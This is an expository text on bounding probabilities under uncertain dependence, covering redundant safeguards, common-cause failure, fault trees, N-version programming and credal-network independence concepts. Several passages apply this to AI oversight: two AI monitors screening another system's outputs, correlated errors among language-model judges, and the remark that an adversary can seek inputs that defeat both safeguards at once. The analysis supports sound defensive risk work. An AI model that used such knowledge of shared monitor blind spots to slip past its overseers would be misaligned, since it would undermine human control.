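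The upper bound of 12.7% covers only catastrophes in which all six premises are true, and a catastrophe could happen by other routes. Someone might, for example, build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. For this reason, Carlsmith calls the original product a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. To bound the total, an analyst needs one more interval, for the probability of a power-seeking catastrophe given that at least one premise is false. If that interval runs from 1% to 3%, the total lies between 2.6% and 15.3%. If it is vacuous, running from 0% to 100%, the upper bound on the total is 100%, however narrow the intervals on the six premises are.

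Listing the other routes one by one can also inflate the upper bound. Twenty far-fetched routes with an upper probability of 2% each can add 40 percentage points to it. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this reverse of Yudkowsky's fallacy, in which a long list of alternatives makes an event look too likely.

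## Two safeguards that must both fail: redundancy and common causes

Engineers often protect against a serious failure by adding a second safeguard, so that harm occurs only if both fail. The harm is a conjunction, like the six-premise catastrophe. Testing each safeguard separately gives the probability that the first fails, P(A), and the probability that the second fails, P(B), but not the probability that the second fails given that the first has, P(B | A). Calculating the probability of harm therefore requires an assumption about how the two failures depend on each other.

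### Three ranges for one pair

Components A and B again each have a probability of failure between 0.05 and 0.2, and here harm occurs exactly when both fail. If they fail independently, the probability of harm lies between 0.05² = 0.0025 and 0.2² = 0.04. If their dependence is unknown, the Boole–Fréchet bounds give a range of 0 to 0.2. The probability reaches 0.2 when each component has a 0.2 probability of failure and whatever causes A to fail also causes B to fail.

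An analyst may be willing to assume *non-negative dependence*, which is weaker than independence. It means that P(A and B) is at least P(A) × P(B), so the failure of one component never makes the failure of the other less likely. This is often plausible, because power cuts, poor maintenance and clever attackers tend to hurt both components. It can be false for components chosen to complement each other, such as one sensor that fails in the heat and another that fails in the cold.

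| Assumption | Both fail | At least one fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independence | 0.0025–0.04 | 0.0975–0.36 |
| Non-negative dependence | 0.0025–0.2 | 0.05–0.36 |
| Unknown dependence | 0–0.2 | 0.05–0.4 |

A single safeguard has an upper probability of failure of 0.2. Adding a second lowers the upper probability of total failure only under independence, so the whole worst-case benefit of redundancy comes from that assumption. Assuming non-negative dependence instead raises only the lower bound, which is rarely the main concern. Dependence matters much less when a single failure is enough for harm, because the upper bound is then 0.36 or 0.4, depending on the assumption.

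Even a modest correlation between failures can remove much of the benefit of redundancy. If two components each fail with probability 0.2, a correlation of 0.25 doubles the probability that both fail, from 0.04 to 0.08. The effect is far larger for reliable devices. Two devices that each fail once in a thousand uses would fail together once in a million if they were independent, but about once in 4,000 with the same correlation.

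### Why the kinds of independence agree

"Independence" in the table can mean strong independence, epistemic independence or epistemic irrelevance in one direction. The bounds on a joint failure are the same for all three, and the proof is short:

1. Start with the weakest assumption, that A is epistemically irrelevant to B. By the chain rule, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).
2. P(A) is at most 0.2. Irrelevance means that B's interval still holds after the news that A has failed, so P(B | A) is also at most 0.2, and the product is at most 0.04.
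3. One distribution that reaches 0.04 makes A and B fail independently, each with probability 0.2. It satisfies strong independence, the strictest of the three assumptions.
4. A stricter assumption never widens the bounds, so the upper bound is 0.04 under all three.

The same steps with the lower ends give 0.0025. The weaker assumptions allow extra distributions, such as the one in the table of 1,000 uses, but that table's joint failure rate of 0.009 is well inside the range that independent distributions already cover.

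The argument extends to any number of components and to any harm that can only become likelier as each failure does. Consider the last component, after the fate of all the others is known. If r is its probability of failure, then

P(harm | the others) = h₀ + r × (h₁ − h₀),

where h₁ is the probability of harm if this component fails and h₀ the probability if it works. Since h₁ is never smaller than h₀, the worst r is the upper end of the interval, whatever has happened to the others. Fix r there and move to the component before it. The harm still can only become likelier as that component fails, so its upper end is the worst choice too. When the procedure reaches the first component, every one of them has the same probability of failure whatever the rest have done, which is ordinary independence.

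The product bounds for a single path of a Markov chain also hold for a complete scenario in a credal network of any shape, as De Bock shows for epistemic irrelevance.

As another example, suppose three devices vote and harm occurs if at least two fail, each again with a probability from 0.05 to 0.2. All three kinds of independence give a range from about 0.007 to 0.104 for the probability of harm. Under unknown dependence the range is 0 to 0.3, and the upper end is worse than the 0.2 for a single device. The probability of harm reaches 0.3 when failures always come in pairs and each pair has a probability of 0.1. The three kinds of independence stop agreeing when a failure can make harm less likely in some circumstances. For instance, if harm occurs when exactly one of A and B fails, the worst-case failure probability for B depends on whether A failed.

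### Fault trees

A *fault tree* is a diagram that breaks a harmful event, called the top event, down into simpler ones. An AND gate passes a failure upwards only if all its inputs fail, and an OR gate passes it if any of them does. In a tree with only these two kinds of gate, an additional failure can never reduce the risk. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) proves that the probability of the top event therefore rises with the probability of each basic event. An analyst can bound it with two calculations, one using the lower end of every basic event's probability interval and the other using the upper ends. For 50 basic events, this replaces a search through 2⁵⁰ combinations.

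A mistake in one interval also has a limited effect. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (2026) shows that, for independent components, changing one component's reliability changes the system's reliability by at most the same amount. If the estimate for a basic event is wrong by 0.01, the answer is wrong by at most 0.01. *Exploiting Bayesian Network Sensitivity Functions for Inference in Credal Networks* (Bolt, De Bock and Renooij, 2016) uses the same idea in larger networks. Where a parameter always affects the result in the same direction, a single distribution can replace its credal set, which reduces the number of combinations.

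This shortcut can give the wrong answer if the same event appears twice in the tree. Suppose A and B also stop working whenever a shared power supply fails, which has a probability between 0.01 and 0.05. The tree has an AND gate above two OR gates, "A or the supply" and "B or the supply". Each OR gate gives 0.0595 to 0.24, and multiplying these gives about 0.004 to 0.058 for the top event. The interval ends are the right ones to use, but the result is wrong because multiplying treats the supply failure in each OR gate as a separate, independent event. Harm occurs if the supply fails or if both components fail on their own, and the probability of that is between 0.012 and 0.088.

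In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) show how to adapt fault trees to advanced AI. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) are more doubtful about mapping component failures this way, because an AI system may fail in ways that nobody included in the tree. Using intervals for the probabilities of the basic events does not account for events missing from the tree.

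### A cause that both safeguards share

A power supply that disables everything is an extreme case, and more often a shared condition only makes each failure more likely. For two AI monitors that screen another system's actions, that condition might be a type of input that is hard for both to classify. In this example, the common cause C has a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. Each safeguard fails with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9 when C is present and between 0.01 and 0.05 when it is absent. The credal network has arrows from C to A and from C to B.

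Given C or its absence, the two failures are independent, so the probability of a joint failure lies between

0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.01² ≈ 0.025

and

0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.05² ≈ 0.245.

The overall probability that A fails lies between 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059 and 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305, and B has the same interval. An analyst with excellent data on each safeguard could find both intervals without ever having thought of C. If the analyst then multiplied the two lower bounds together and the two upper bounds together, the interval for both safeguards failing would be about 0.003 to 0.093. Its lower bound is about seven times too low, and its upper bound is less than half the correct value.

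A more cautious concept of independence would not help this analyst. In the graph without arrows, strong independence and epistemic irrelevance both give 0.003 to 0.093. In the graph with arrows, both give 0.025 to 0.245, because C and the two failures still change the probability of harm in one direction only. Epistemic irrelevance allows some correlation, but it requires B's probability of failure to stay below 0.305 after A has failed. In the full network, that probability is 0.80 when every probability is at its upper end. For this harm, a missing arrow matters more than the choice among independence concepts. An analyst who suspects a common cause but cannot describe it could fall back on unknown dependence, whose range of 0 to 0.305 contains the correct range.

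The error grows as the designer adds safeguards of the same type:

| Number of safeguards | With the common cause | Without its arrows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.025–0.245 | 0.003–0.093 |
| 3 | 0.013–0.219 | 0.0002–0.028 |
| 10 | 0.0001–0.105 | below 0.00001 |

With ten safeguards, the probability that all fail is close to zero in the model without arrows, but the correct upper bound on that probability is still above 10%. Removing C would help far more than adding safeguards, since the upper bound for just two safeguards would then be 0.0025.

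### Programs written separately

Software engineers once hoped to avoid common causes by having separate teams write the same program. In *N-version programming*, several versions run in parallel and the system uses the majority output. The case for it depends on the assumption that independently written programs also fail independently. Knight and Leveson directly tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

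Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. Each then ran on a million more random cases. A version failed a case if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

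The individual programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 127 expected under independence according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight versions failed at once. The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives a different answer in borderline cases once the computer rounds its numbers. Programmers at different universities also shared faults, so having different teachers was not enough to prevent them.

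Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one application and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. They concluded that an N-version system may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that N-version programming is useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating what it involved.

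We would expect this result because some inputs are harder than others, and difficulty acts as a common cause of failure. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a hard input with probability 0.5 and never fails on the others. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.25%, which is 100 times the product of their failure rates, even though their failures are independent on any given input.

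Testing cannot easily rule out dependence between failures in very reliable systems. If each of two programs fails once in 100,000 runs, independence implies one joint failure in ten billion runs, and confirming that rate would take tens of billions of runs. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at such low failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

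Coding agents have made extra versions easy to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more failed together in 429 of a million cases, against the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many programs had the same geometrical error, computing the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Changing the agent or the language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

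Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times in a million on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times, a reduction of two-thirds. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, a majority vote would have failed about 0.3 times in a million on average, a reduction of more than 99.9%.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shortfall on 224 programming problems with twelve models. Combining five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, that share fell below 30%.

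### Language models that make the same mistakes

The same problem could affect AI systems that check each other's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of language models on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. In another dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

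Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often in their errors. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these similarities. Better models may therefore not make better independent checks.

These figures describe how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, which is the joint failure in the two-safeguard example. If a system raises an alarm whenever two models disagree, an error escapes it with probability P(both wrong) × P(same answer | both wrong), and raising the second factor from 33% to 60% nearly doubles the result. Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because one wrong option may look much better than the others, and people might choose it too. Whatever the reason for a shared error, a checker that makes the same error will miss it. Kim and colleagues found that a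 model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their errors as correct when it shares them.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, while the best single model scored 91%, although for 98% of the questions at least one model gave the correct answer.

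*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates two sources of error in rough numerical estimates. Once the average error on each question is subtracted, the answers of two teammates running the same model are almost uncorrelated. The average errors of different models correlate at 0.83 across questions, or between 0.60 and 0.69 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. This fits a network in which the question is a common cause of the models' errors. Asking one model many times averages out the random part of its error but not the shared part.

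The correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three safeguards each fail half the time and any two of them are independent. If the number of failures is always even, the three never all fail together, but if it is always odd, they do so a quarter of the time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models studied were wrong on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while calculations from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1% to 2.3%. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would look like a mistake that every model shares. If the figure is right, no method of choosing among the models' answers could score above 94.8% on this set.

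These studies covered exam questions, estimates and short programs, but not safeguards under attack. An adversary can search for inputs on which both safeguards fail, so the average rate of joint failure may greatly understate the risk under attack.

### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers met the problem of shared failures long ago, in backup pumps and diesel generators. Double failures are too rare to give a good direct estimate of P(B | A), but engineers can sort past failures by whether the cause affected one device or the whole group. The *beta-factor model* summarises this in one number. If Q is the probability that a device fails, a fraction β of it comes from causes that disable all the devices together, and the rest from causes that affect one device alone. For two devices,

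P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

With β = 0.1 and Q between 0.05 and 0.2, the probability that both devices fail ranges from about 0.007 to 0.052. If β is also uncertain, say between 0.05 and 0.2, the range widens to about 0.005 to 0.066. The devices fail independently when β is 0 and always fail together when it is 1. An analyst who knows nothing about β must allow any value from 0 to 1, which gives bounds of 0.0025 and 0.2, the same as for non-negative dependence.

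The first term is much larger than the second when devices are reliable. For Q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, shared causes contribute 0.0001 and separate causes less than 0.000001. Further copies can't bring the total below βQ, so with β = 0.1 redundancy reduces the risk tenfold at most. In the coding-agent experiment, the vote of three programs failed about a third as often as a single program, which is what a β of one third would produce. The comparison is loose because the model assumes identical devices, whereas the programs' failure counts ranged from zero to more than 10,000.

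In a credal network, the beta-factor model corresponds to a common cause that always defeats every safeguard, so it cannot represent a cause that disables only two devices out of three. The *alpha-factor model* can, because it has a separate fraction for failures that involve one device, two devices and so on. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, replace each fraction with a lower and an upper expectation, and add a parameter for how fast these bounds respond to data. Suppose engineers initially put the share of double failures between 0.01 and 0.3 and give this opinion the weight of ten observations. They then record 50 failures, three of them double. The lower expectation becomes (3 + 10 × 0.01)/60 ≈ 0.05 and the upper becomes (3 + 10 × 0.3)/60 = 0.10. The method suits a field with decades of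 failure records, which AI safeguards do not yet have.

### Probability bounds analysis

Scott Ferson and colleagues developed *probability bounds analysis* for calculations where both the distributions and the dependence between them are uncertain. For a quantity such as the cost of an accident, the analyst draws a lower and an upper curve for the probability that it stays below each value, and any distribution between the curves is possible. For yes/no events, the two curves reduce to a probability interval. Wisakanto and colleagues liken the broad likelihood bands in their AI framework to this approach. Bands alone do not determine how to combine two risks. Probability bounds analysis lets the analyst choose independence, non-negative dependence or unknown dependence separately at each step, instead of making one assumption throughout.

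Suppose harm occurs if A and B both fail or if an unrelated accident D happens, where D has a probability between 0.01 and 0.02. Treating all three events as independent gives a range of about 0.012 to 0.059 for the probability of harm. If the analyst drops the assumption for A and B but keeps D independent of them, the range becomes 0.01 to 0.216. Dropping it for D as well raises the upper bound only to 0.22. Nearly all the risk of a wrong answer comes from assuming that A and B are independent, so an investigation of possible common causes should start with those two.

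Working through a tree one gate at a time can make the bounds wider than necessary. In the example with the shared power supply, assuming unknown dependence at every gate gives bounds of 0 to 0.25. The true lower bound is 0.01, because a failure of the supply alone can cause the harm. This error is conservative because it only widens the bounds, whereas multiplying the same two gates' probabilities as if they were independent put the upper bound too low, at 0.058 instead of 0.088.

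## Two uncertain sources compared: where the assumptions give different bounds

When harm requires two safeguards to fail, strong independence, epistemic independence and one-way irrelevance all give the same bounds, because either failure can only make harm more likely. But the three assumptions give three different ranges for a question such as whether two sources of information agree, because a yes from one source makes agreement more likely if the other has answered yes and less likely if it has answered no.

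### The probability that two sources agree

Mauá and colleagues work through an example adapted from Walley's 1991 book. Two sources each answer yes or no, and each answers yes with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. The problem is to bound the probability that their answers agree.

Under unknown dependence, the probability that the two sources agree can be anything from 0 to 1, because two sources that each answer yes half the time may always agree or never agree.

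Under strong independence, the sources answer yes with some fixed probabilities p and q, and

P(agree) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

This equals 0.5 whenever p or q is 0.5, and it is largest when both are 0.6, at 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52.

Now assume only that the first source is epistemically irrelevant to the second. The second source answers yes with probability a after a yes from the first, and with probability b after a no. Both a and b must lie between 0.5 and 0.6, but they need not be equal:

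P(agree) = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b).

The maximum is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.56, reached when a = 0.6 and b = 0.5. The minimum is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45, reached when a = 0.5 and b = 0.6.

Epistemic independence excludes both of these distributions because they violate the irrelevance of the second source to the first. Under the distribution that gives 0.56, for example, if the second source answers yes, the probability that the first did too rises to 0.36/0.56, or about 0.64, which is outside the first source's interval. The remaining range is 5/11 to 5/9, or about 0.455 to 0.556.

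The credal set for epistemic independence has six extreme points. In four of them the sources are independent in the ordinary sense, each with a probability of 0.5 or 0.6. The other two produce the bounds:

| | Both yes | Only first yes | Only second yes | Both no | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most agreement | 3/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 5/9 |
| Least agreement | 3/11 | 3/11 | 3/11 | 2/11 | 5/11 |

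In the row with the most agreement, the second source answers yes with probability 3/5 = 0.6 if the first answers yes, and 2/4 = 0.5 if the first answers no. In the row with the least agreement, these probabilities are 3/6 = 0.5 and 3/5 = 0.6. Both rows are symmetric in the two sources, so the figures are the same for the first source conditional on the second. Every conditional probability is at one end of its interval.

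The ranges differ because strong independence requires the second source's probability of yes, q, to be the same whatever the first source answers, while irrelevance lets q vary with that answer within its interval. Agreement is most likely when q is as high as possible after a yes and as low as possible after a no. If the first source's probability of yes is 0.6, letting q vary adds 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 to the upper bound, raising it from 0.52 to 0.56.

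An analyst can get the range of 0.45 to 0.56 without an irrelevance assumption, by drawing an arrow from the first source to the second and giving the second the same interval, 0.5 to 0.6, for each of the first source's answers. With this arrow, the strong and epistemic extensions coincide, as they did for the six premises. One-way irrelevance therefore amounts to allowing one source to influence the other, up to a limit.

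Couso, Moral and Walley (1999), in *Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities*, ask a similar question: if one ball is drawn from each of two urns, will the two balls have the same colour? Each urn holds ten balls. The first has 5 red, 2 white and 3 of unknown colour, so the probability of drawing red is between 0.5 and 0.8. The second has 3 red, 3 white and 4 unknown, which gives 0.3 to 0.7.

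| Assumption | Two sources agree | Two balls match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown dependence | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| One-way irrelevance | 0.45–0.56 | 0.30–0.70 |
| Epistemic independence | 0.455–0.556 | 0.32–0.68 |
| Strong independence | 0.50–0.52 | 0.38–0.62 |

The figures for one-way irrelevance in the urn example apply when the first draw is irrelevant to the second. If only the second draw is irrelevant to the first, the range becomes 0.29 to 0.71. Couso and colleagues also describe a case between unknown dependence and irrelevance, in which someone draws the balls independently but then paints the blank ones by an unknown procedure. The range is then 0.21 to 0.79.

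The choice among the three kinds of independence matters much less for rare events. If the two components each fail with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2, the probability that exactly one fails is between 0.095 and 0.320 under strong independence, and between 0.094 and 0.330 under epistemic independence. Most of that range comes from not knowing the failure rates. When both probabilities are close to one half, their exact values hardly affect how often independent sources agree, so almost all the uncertainty comes from the possible dependence between the sources.

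### Two evaluators and a review queue

Suppose two evaluators screen an AI system's outputs, and a human reviews any output on which they disagree. Each evaluator flags an output with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. Out of 1,000 outputs, the expected number of reviews is 480 to 500 under strong independence but 444 to 545 under epistemic independence. A team that plans for 500 reviews could be understaffed if the evaluators tend to disagree. If they tend to agree, humans will review fewer outputs than intended, and those they don't see may include some that both evaluators got wrong.

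Once the evaluators are running, the team can measure how often they disagree. A few thousand cases are enough to distinguish a rate of 45% from one of 48%, and the measured rate is then a better guide than any independence assumption. The choice of assumption matters while the team has tested each evaluator only separately and has no joint data.

### Arguments about strong independence

Couso and colleagues list the conditions under which strong independence is appropriate. Each outcome must come from a random process with a single, unknown distribution. The two processes must be independent in the ordinary sense, and the analyst must know of no link between the two distributions. Independent draws from two urns meet these conditions.

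Strong independence also preserves the rules for reading a Bayesian network. The main one is *d-separation*, a test for whether two variables are independent given some observations. The modeller traces every path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A node where two arrows meet head to head blocks the path unless the observations include that node or one of its descendants. Any other node blocks the path if the observations include it. If every path is blocked, the variables are independent given the observations. Cozman proves that every independence found by this test also holds in the strong extension, provided that every combination of values has a positive probability.

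Cozman uses the two-source example to show that, under epistemic independence, local changes to the network require a global recalculation. Suppose an expert reports that the second source answers yes with a probability of exactly 0.6. Because the sources are supposed to be independent, an analyst might put this value into each of the six extreme points and leave the first source's conditional probabilities alone. The sources are then no longer independent in the revised set. After a no from the first source, the probability that the second answers yes can be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.65, because the two extra extreme points link the sources in a way that was compatible only with the old probabilities. If the analyst instead recalculates the whole extension, epistemic independence implies ordinary independence, since the second source's probability is exact, and the probability of agreement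 lies between 0.50 and 0.52.

Cozman turns this weakness into an argument for strong independence. Cozman's *strong Markov condition* adds to the ordinary one that the independence must survive any change in beliefs about the non-descendants. With convex local sets, epistemic independence under the strong Markov condition turns out to be equivalent to strong independence. The main step of the proof is short:

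1. Replace the beliefs about the non-descendants with a single distribution of any kind. The strong Markov condition still has to hold.
2. Suppose that, at some extreme point, the probability of X varied with a non-descendant D even when the parents were known.
3. Observing X would then change the probability of D. But D now has a single exact probability, and epistemic independence does not allow an observation to change it.
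4. The probability of X therefore cannot vary with D at any extreme point, which is what strong independence requires.

This only partly answers the complaint that strong independence merely copies a formula from ordinary probability. As Cozman acknowledges, the definition of a change in beliefs still refers to individual distributions in the set. *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012) offers a different motivation, which also works with individual distributions. It requires two independent variables to have zero mutual information, meaning that neither carries information about the other, and derives a joint set that satisfies strong independence.

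The main objection to strong independence is that it presupposes an exact model in which the variables are independent. De Cooman, Miranda and Zaffalon ask in *Independent Natural Extension* why we should not "take the expert at her word". If an expert says only that learning about either source would not change her view of the other, her statements support a range of 0.455 to 0.556, but strong independence would commit her to 0.50 to 0.52. De Cooman and colleagues think strong independence became more popular partly because researchers extended the ordinary concept of independence uncritically, and partly because they lacked mathematical tools for epistemic independence.

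Another objection is that the strong extension is convex, so it contains mixtures of independent distributions, and the sources are usually dependent under such mixtures. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) concludes that conditional independence is incompatible with representing beliefs by convex sets. Cozman replies that adding mixtures does not change any lower or upper expectation, and that two people with the same lower and upper expectations for everything should count as having the same beliefs.

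This reply works if people reveal their beliefs only by accepting or refusing bets one at a time. It is weaker for choices among three or more options. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and you may take $1 if it lands heads, $1 if it lands tails, or 60 cents for certain. Under either distribution, one of the bets has an expected value of 80 cents. The 60 cents is the best option only under some mixtures of the two distributions, such as the one that gives heads a probability of 0.5. Levi's rule, *E-admissibility*, permits every option that is best under some distribution in the set, so it permits the 60 cents only if the set includes such a mixture. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld has long argued that comparing options two at a time misses such distinctions. De Bock and de Cooman (2021), in *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, studied a definition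 of irrelevance for choices among any number of options. They found that its consequences are very strong and could serve as an argument for E-admissibility.

The definition by extreme points has a further gap, which Couso and colleagues illustrate with two urns whose 20 balls are either all red or all white. The joint set has two extreme points, and the colours are certain under each. A certain event is independent of every other event, so both points pass the test for independence, even though the colour of a ball from one urn reveals the colour of a ball from the other. Couso and colleagues therefore reserve the term "strong independence" for the largest set that passes the test, which also allows one all-red urn and one all-white urn. The strong extension of a network always satisfies strong independence, because it combines the extreme points of the local sets in every possible way.

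### Arguments about epistemic irrelevance

The case for epistemic irrelevance is that an expert can affirm it directly, without believing in an unknown true distribution or knowing whether the sources interact. Couso, Moral and Walley agreed that several definitions of independence are useful, but disagreed about which is most useful when no random process underlies the judgement. Walley preferred the epistemic concepts because they are simple to interpret in terms of betting. Couso and Moral thought that strong independence applies whenever the two outcomes have no causal connection, even without a random process. All three accepted that nobody had yet justified strong independence in terms of behaviour without already assuming ordinary independence.

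Critics of irrelevance point to its asymmetry, which can be large. In one of the urn examples, the colour of the first ball determines whether the second ball comes from urn 2 or urn 3, each with a probability of red between 0.3 and 0.7. Learning the first colour leaves the interval for the second ball unchanged. But learning that the second ball is red widens the interval for the first from 0.5–0.8 to about 0.30–0.90. This effect, in which an observation makes a probability less precise, is called *dilation*.

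De Bock considers the asymmetry natural and also defends it on practical grounds. In a network, irrelevance extends the expert's interval for a variable given its parents to cases where other non-descendants are also known. The reverse statement would not be as simple to interpret in terms of the expert's intervals.

A more technical criticism of epistemic independence involves the *graphoid properties*, which are rules for deriving new independence statements from old ones. One of them is *contraction*: if news is irrelevant to S, and also irrelevant to W once S is known, then it is irrelevant to S and W together. Ordinary independence obeys this rule, but Cozman's four-event chain shows that epistemic independence can violate it.

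A small example helps explain the failure. Event S has a probability of either 0.4 or 0.6, and so does event W if S happens. (If S does not happen, W has a probability of 0.5.) We can learn from a technician's note whether the two unknown probabilities are equal or different. Either way, the intervals for S and for W given S are still 0.4 to 0.6. But the probability that both events happen lies between 0.16 and 0.36 if the probabilities are equal, and is exactly 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 if they are different. The note is therefore irrelevant to S and to W given S, but it can change the bounds on the probability that both happen.

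De Bock argues that such cases are normal and that contraction should not be an axiom. Contraction rests on the assumption that beliefs about S and about W given S determine all beliefs about the pair. This is true for a single distribution but not for a set of distributions, which can also contain information about how the two probabilities are linked.

Contraction can fail in some credal sets but still hold in the one an analyst uses. De Bock and de Cooman (2013), in *Credal networks under epistemic irrelevance using sets of desirable gambles*, proved that every irrelevance statement read off the graph holds in the epistemic extension, and that these statements satisfy contraction and every other graphoid property except symmetry. They replaced d-separation with an asymmetric version. To show that X is irrelevant to Y, the modeller follows the paths from X to Y, and an observed node blocks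 a path only if the path leaves that node in the direction of an arrow. In the chain smoking → lung cancer → test result, knowing whether the patient has cancer makes smoking irrelevant to the test result, but the graph does not guarantee the reverse. An observed common cause blocks the path in both directions.

This result makes Cozman's counterexample matter much less in practice. In the chain W → X → Y → Z, the new test shows that W is irrelevant to Z once X is known. Cozman's credal set violates that statement while satisfying all the local ones. But it is not the epistemic extension, so an analyst who always uses that extension will not run into the problem. The difficulty with revising one probability at a time remains, because it arose in the epistemic extension of two unconnected sources.

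### Reading the arrows as causes

Many people who draw a network want its arrows to represent causes. For ordinary Bayesian networks, two conditions support this reading. The *causal Markov condition* makes each variable independent of its non-effects given its direct causes, and *minimality* means that removing any arrow would break that condition. Kinney (2018) argues in *Imprecise Bayesian Networks as Causal Models* that neither strong nor epistemic independence fits these conditions well.

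The problem arises for variables that are epistemically but not strongly independent, such as the two sources. They are independent under some distributions in their joint credal set and dependent under others. An analyst who applies strong independence must therefore draw an arrow between them, which may be a false positive, while one who applies epistemic independence leaves the arrow out, which may be a false negative.

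Kinney adapts the urn example to show how serious a false negative can be. Each urn now holds 100 balls, and the colour of the first ball again decides which urn supplies the second. If the first urn has 68 red balls and the other two have 69 and 37, the second ball is red with probability 0.69 after a red ball and 0.37 after a white one, so the first draw clearly influences the second. Yet all the conditional probabilities stay inside the original intervals, whichever draw we condition on, and the numbers are compatible with epistemic independence.

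This argument depends on the strict standard that every distribution in the credal set must support the causal graph. Kinney considers relaxing it. Requiring only one supportive distribution would be far too weak, since a nearly vacuous set would then justify almost any graph. One could also tolerate false negatives but not false positives, but Kinney objects that this choice would rest on practical or ethical reasons instead of evidence. Another option is to exclude all variables that are epistemically but not strongly independent, but Kinney objects that this would rule out many reasonable models. Kinney concludes that causal modelling with imprecise probabilities is possible, but the arrows are more ambiguous than in an ordinary network.

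A risk analyst can legitimately decide whether to draw an arrow for practical reasons, which usually favour drawing it. An unnecessary arrow between two evaluators widens the range for agreement to 0.45–0.56 if the analyst repeats the same interval. Leaving out a needed arrow can hide a dependence much stronger than the intervals allow, as when two safeguard failures have a common cause. But an arrow drawn for caution is not evidence of a causal mechanism, and analysts should not use it to predict the effect of an intervention.

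### One unknown probability used twice

In a separately specified network, neither strong independence nor epistemic irrelevance allows for parameter dependence, such as two intervals that refer to the same unknown number. Suppose the two evaluators are copies of one model, and each flags a case with the same unknown probability p, between 0.1 and 0.5. Given p, they err independently. The probability that the first copy flags a case and the second does not is p(1 − p), which lies between 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the network treats the two uses of p as separate, the first copy can have a probability of 0.1 while the second has 0.5, or the reverse, so the range widens to between 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

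Couso and colleagues call the assumption of a shared distribution *repetition independence* and regard it as the right one for repeated trials of a single experiment. They also show that a weaker link between the two distributions can narrow the bounds. If all seven balls of unknown colour in their original pair of urns have the same colour, the probability of drawing white from the first urn and red from the second lies between 0.14 and 0.15, compared with 0.06 to 0.35 under strong independence.

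For the original two sources, which answer yes with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, the results are:

| Question | Epistemic independence | Strong independence | Strong independence, same unknown p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do the sources agree? | 0.455–0.556 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 |
| Does the first answer yes and the second no? | 0.20–0.30 | 0.20–0.30 | 0.24–0.25 |

The choice between epistemic and strong independence changes only the bounds on agreement, and the shared parameter changes only the bounds on the particular pair of answers, so an analyst has to consider the two issues separately.

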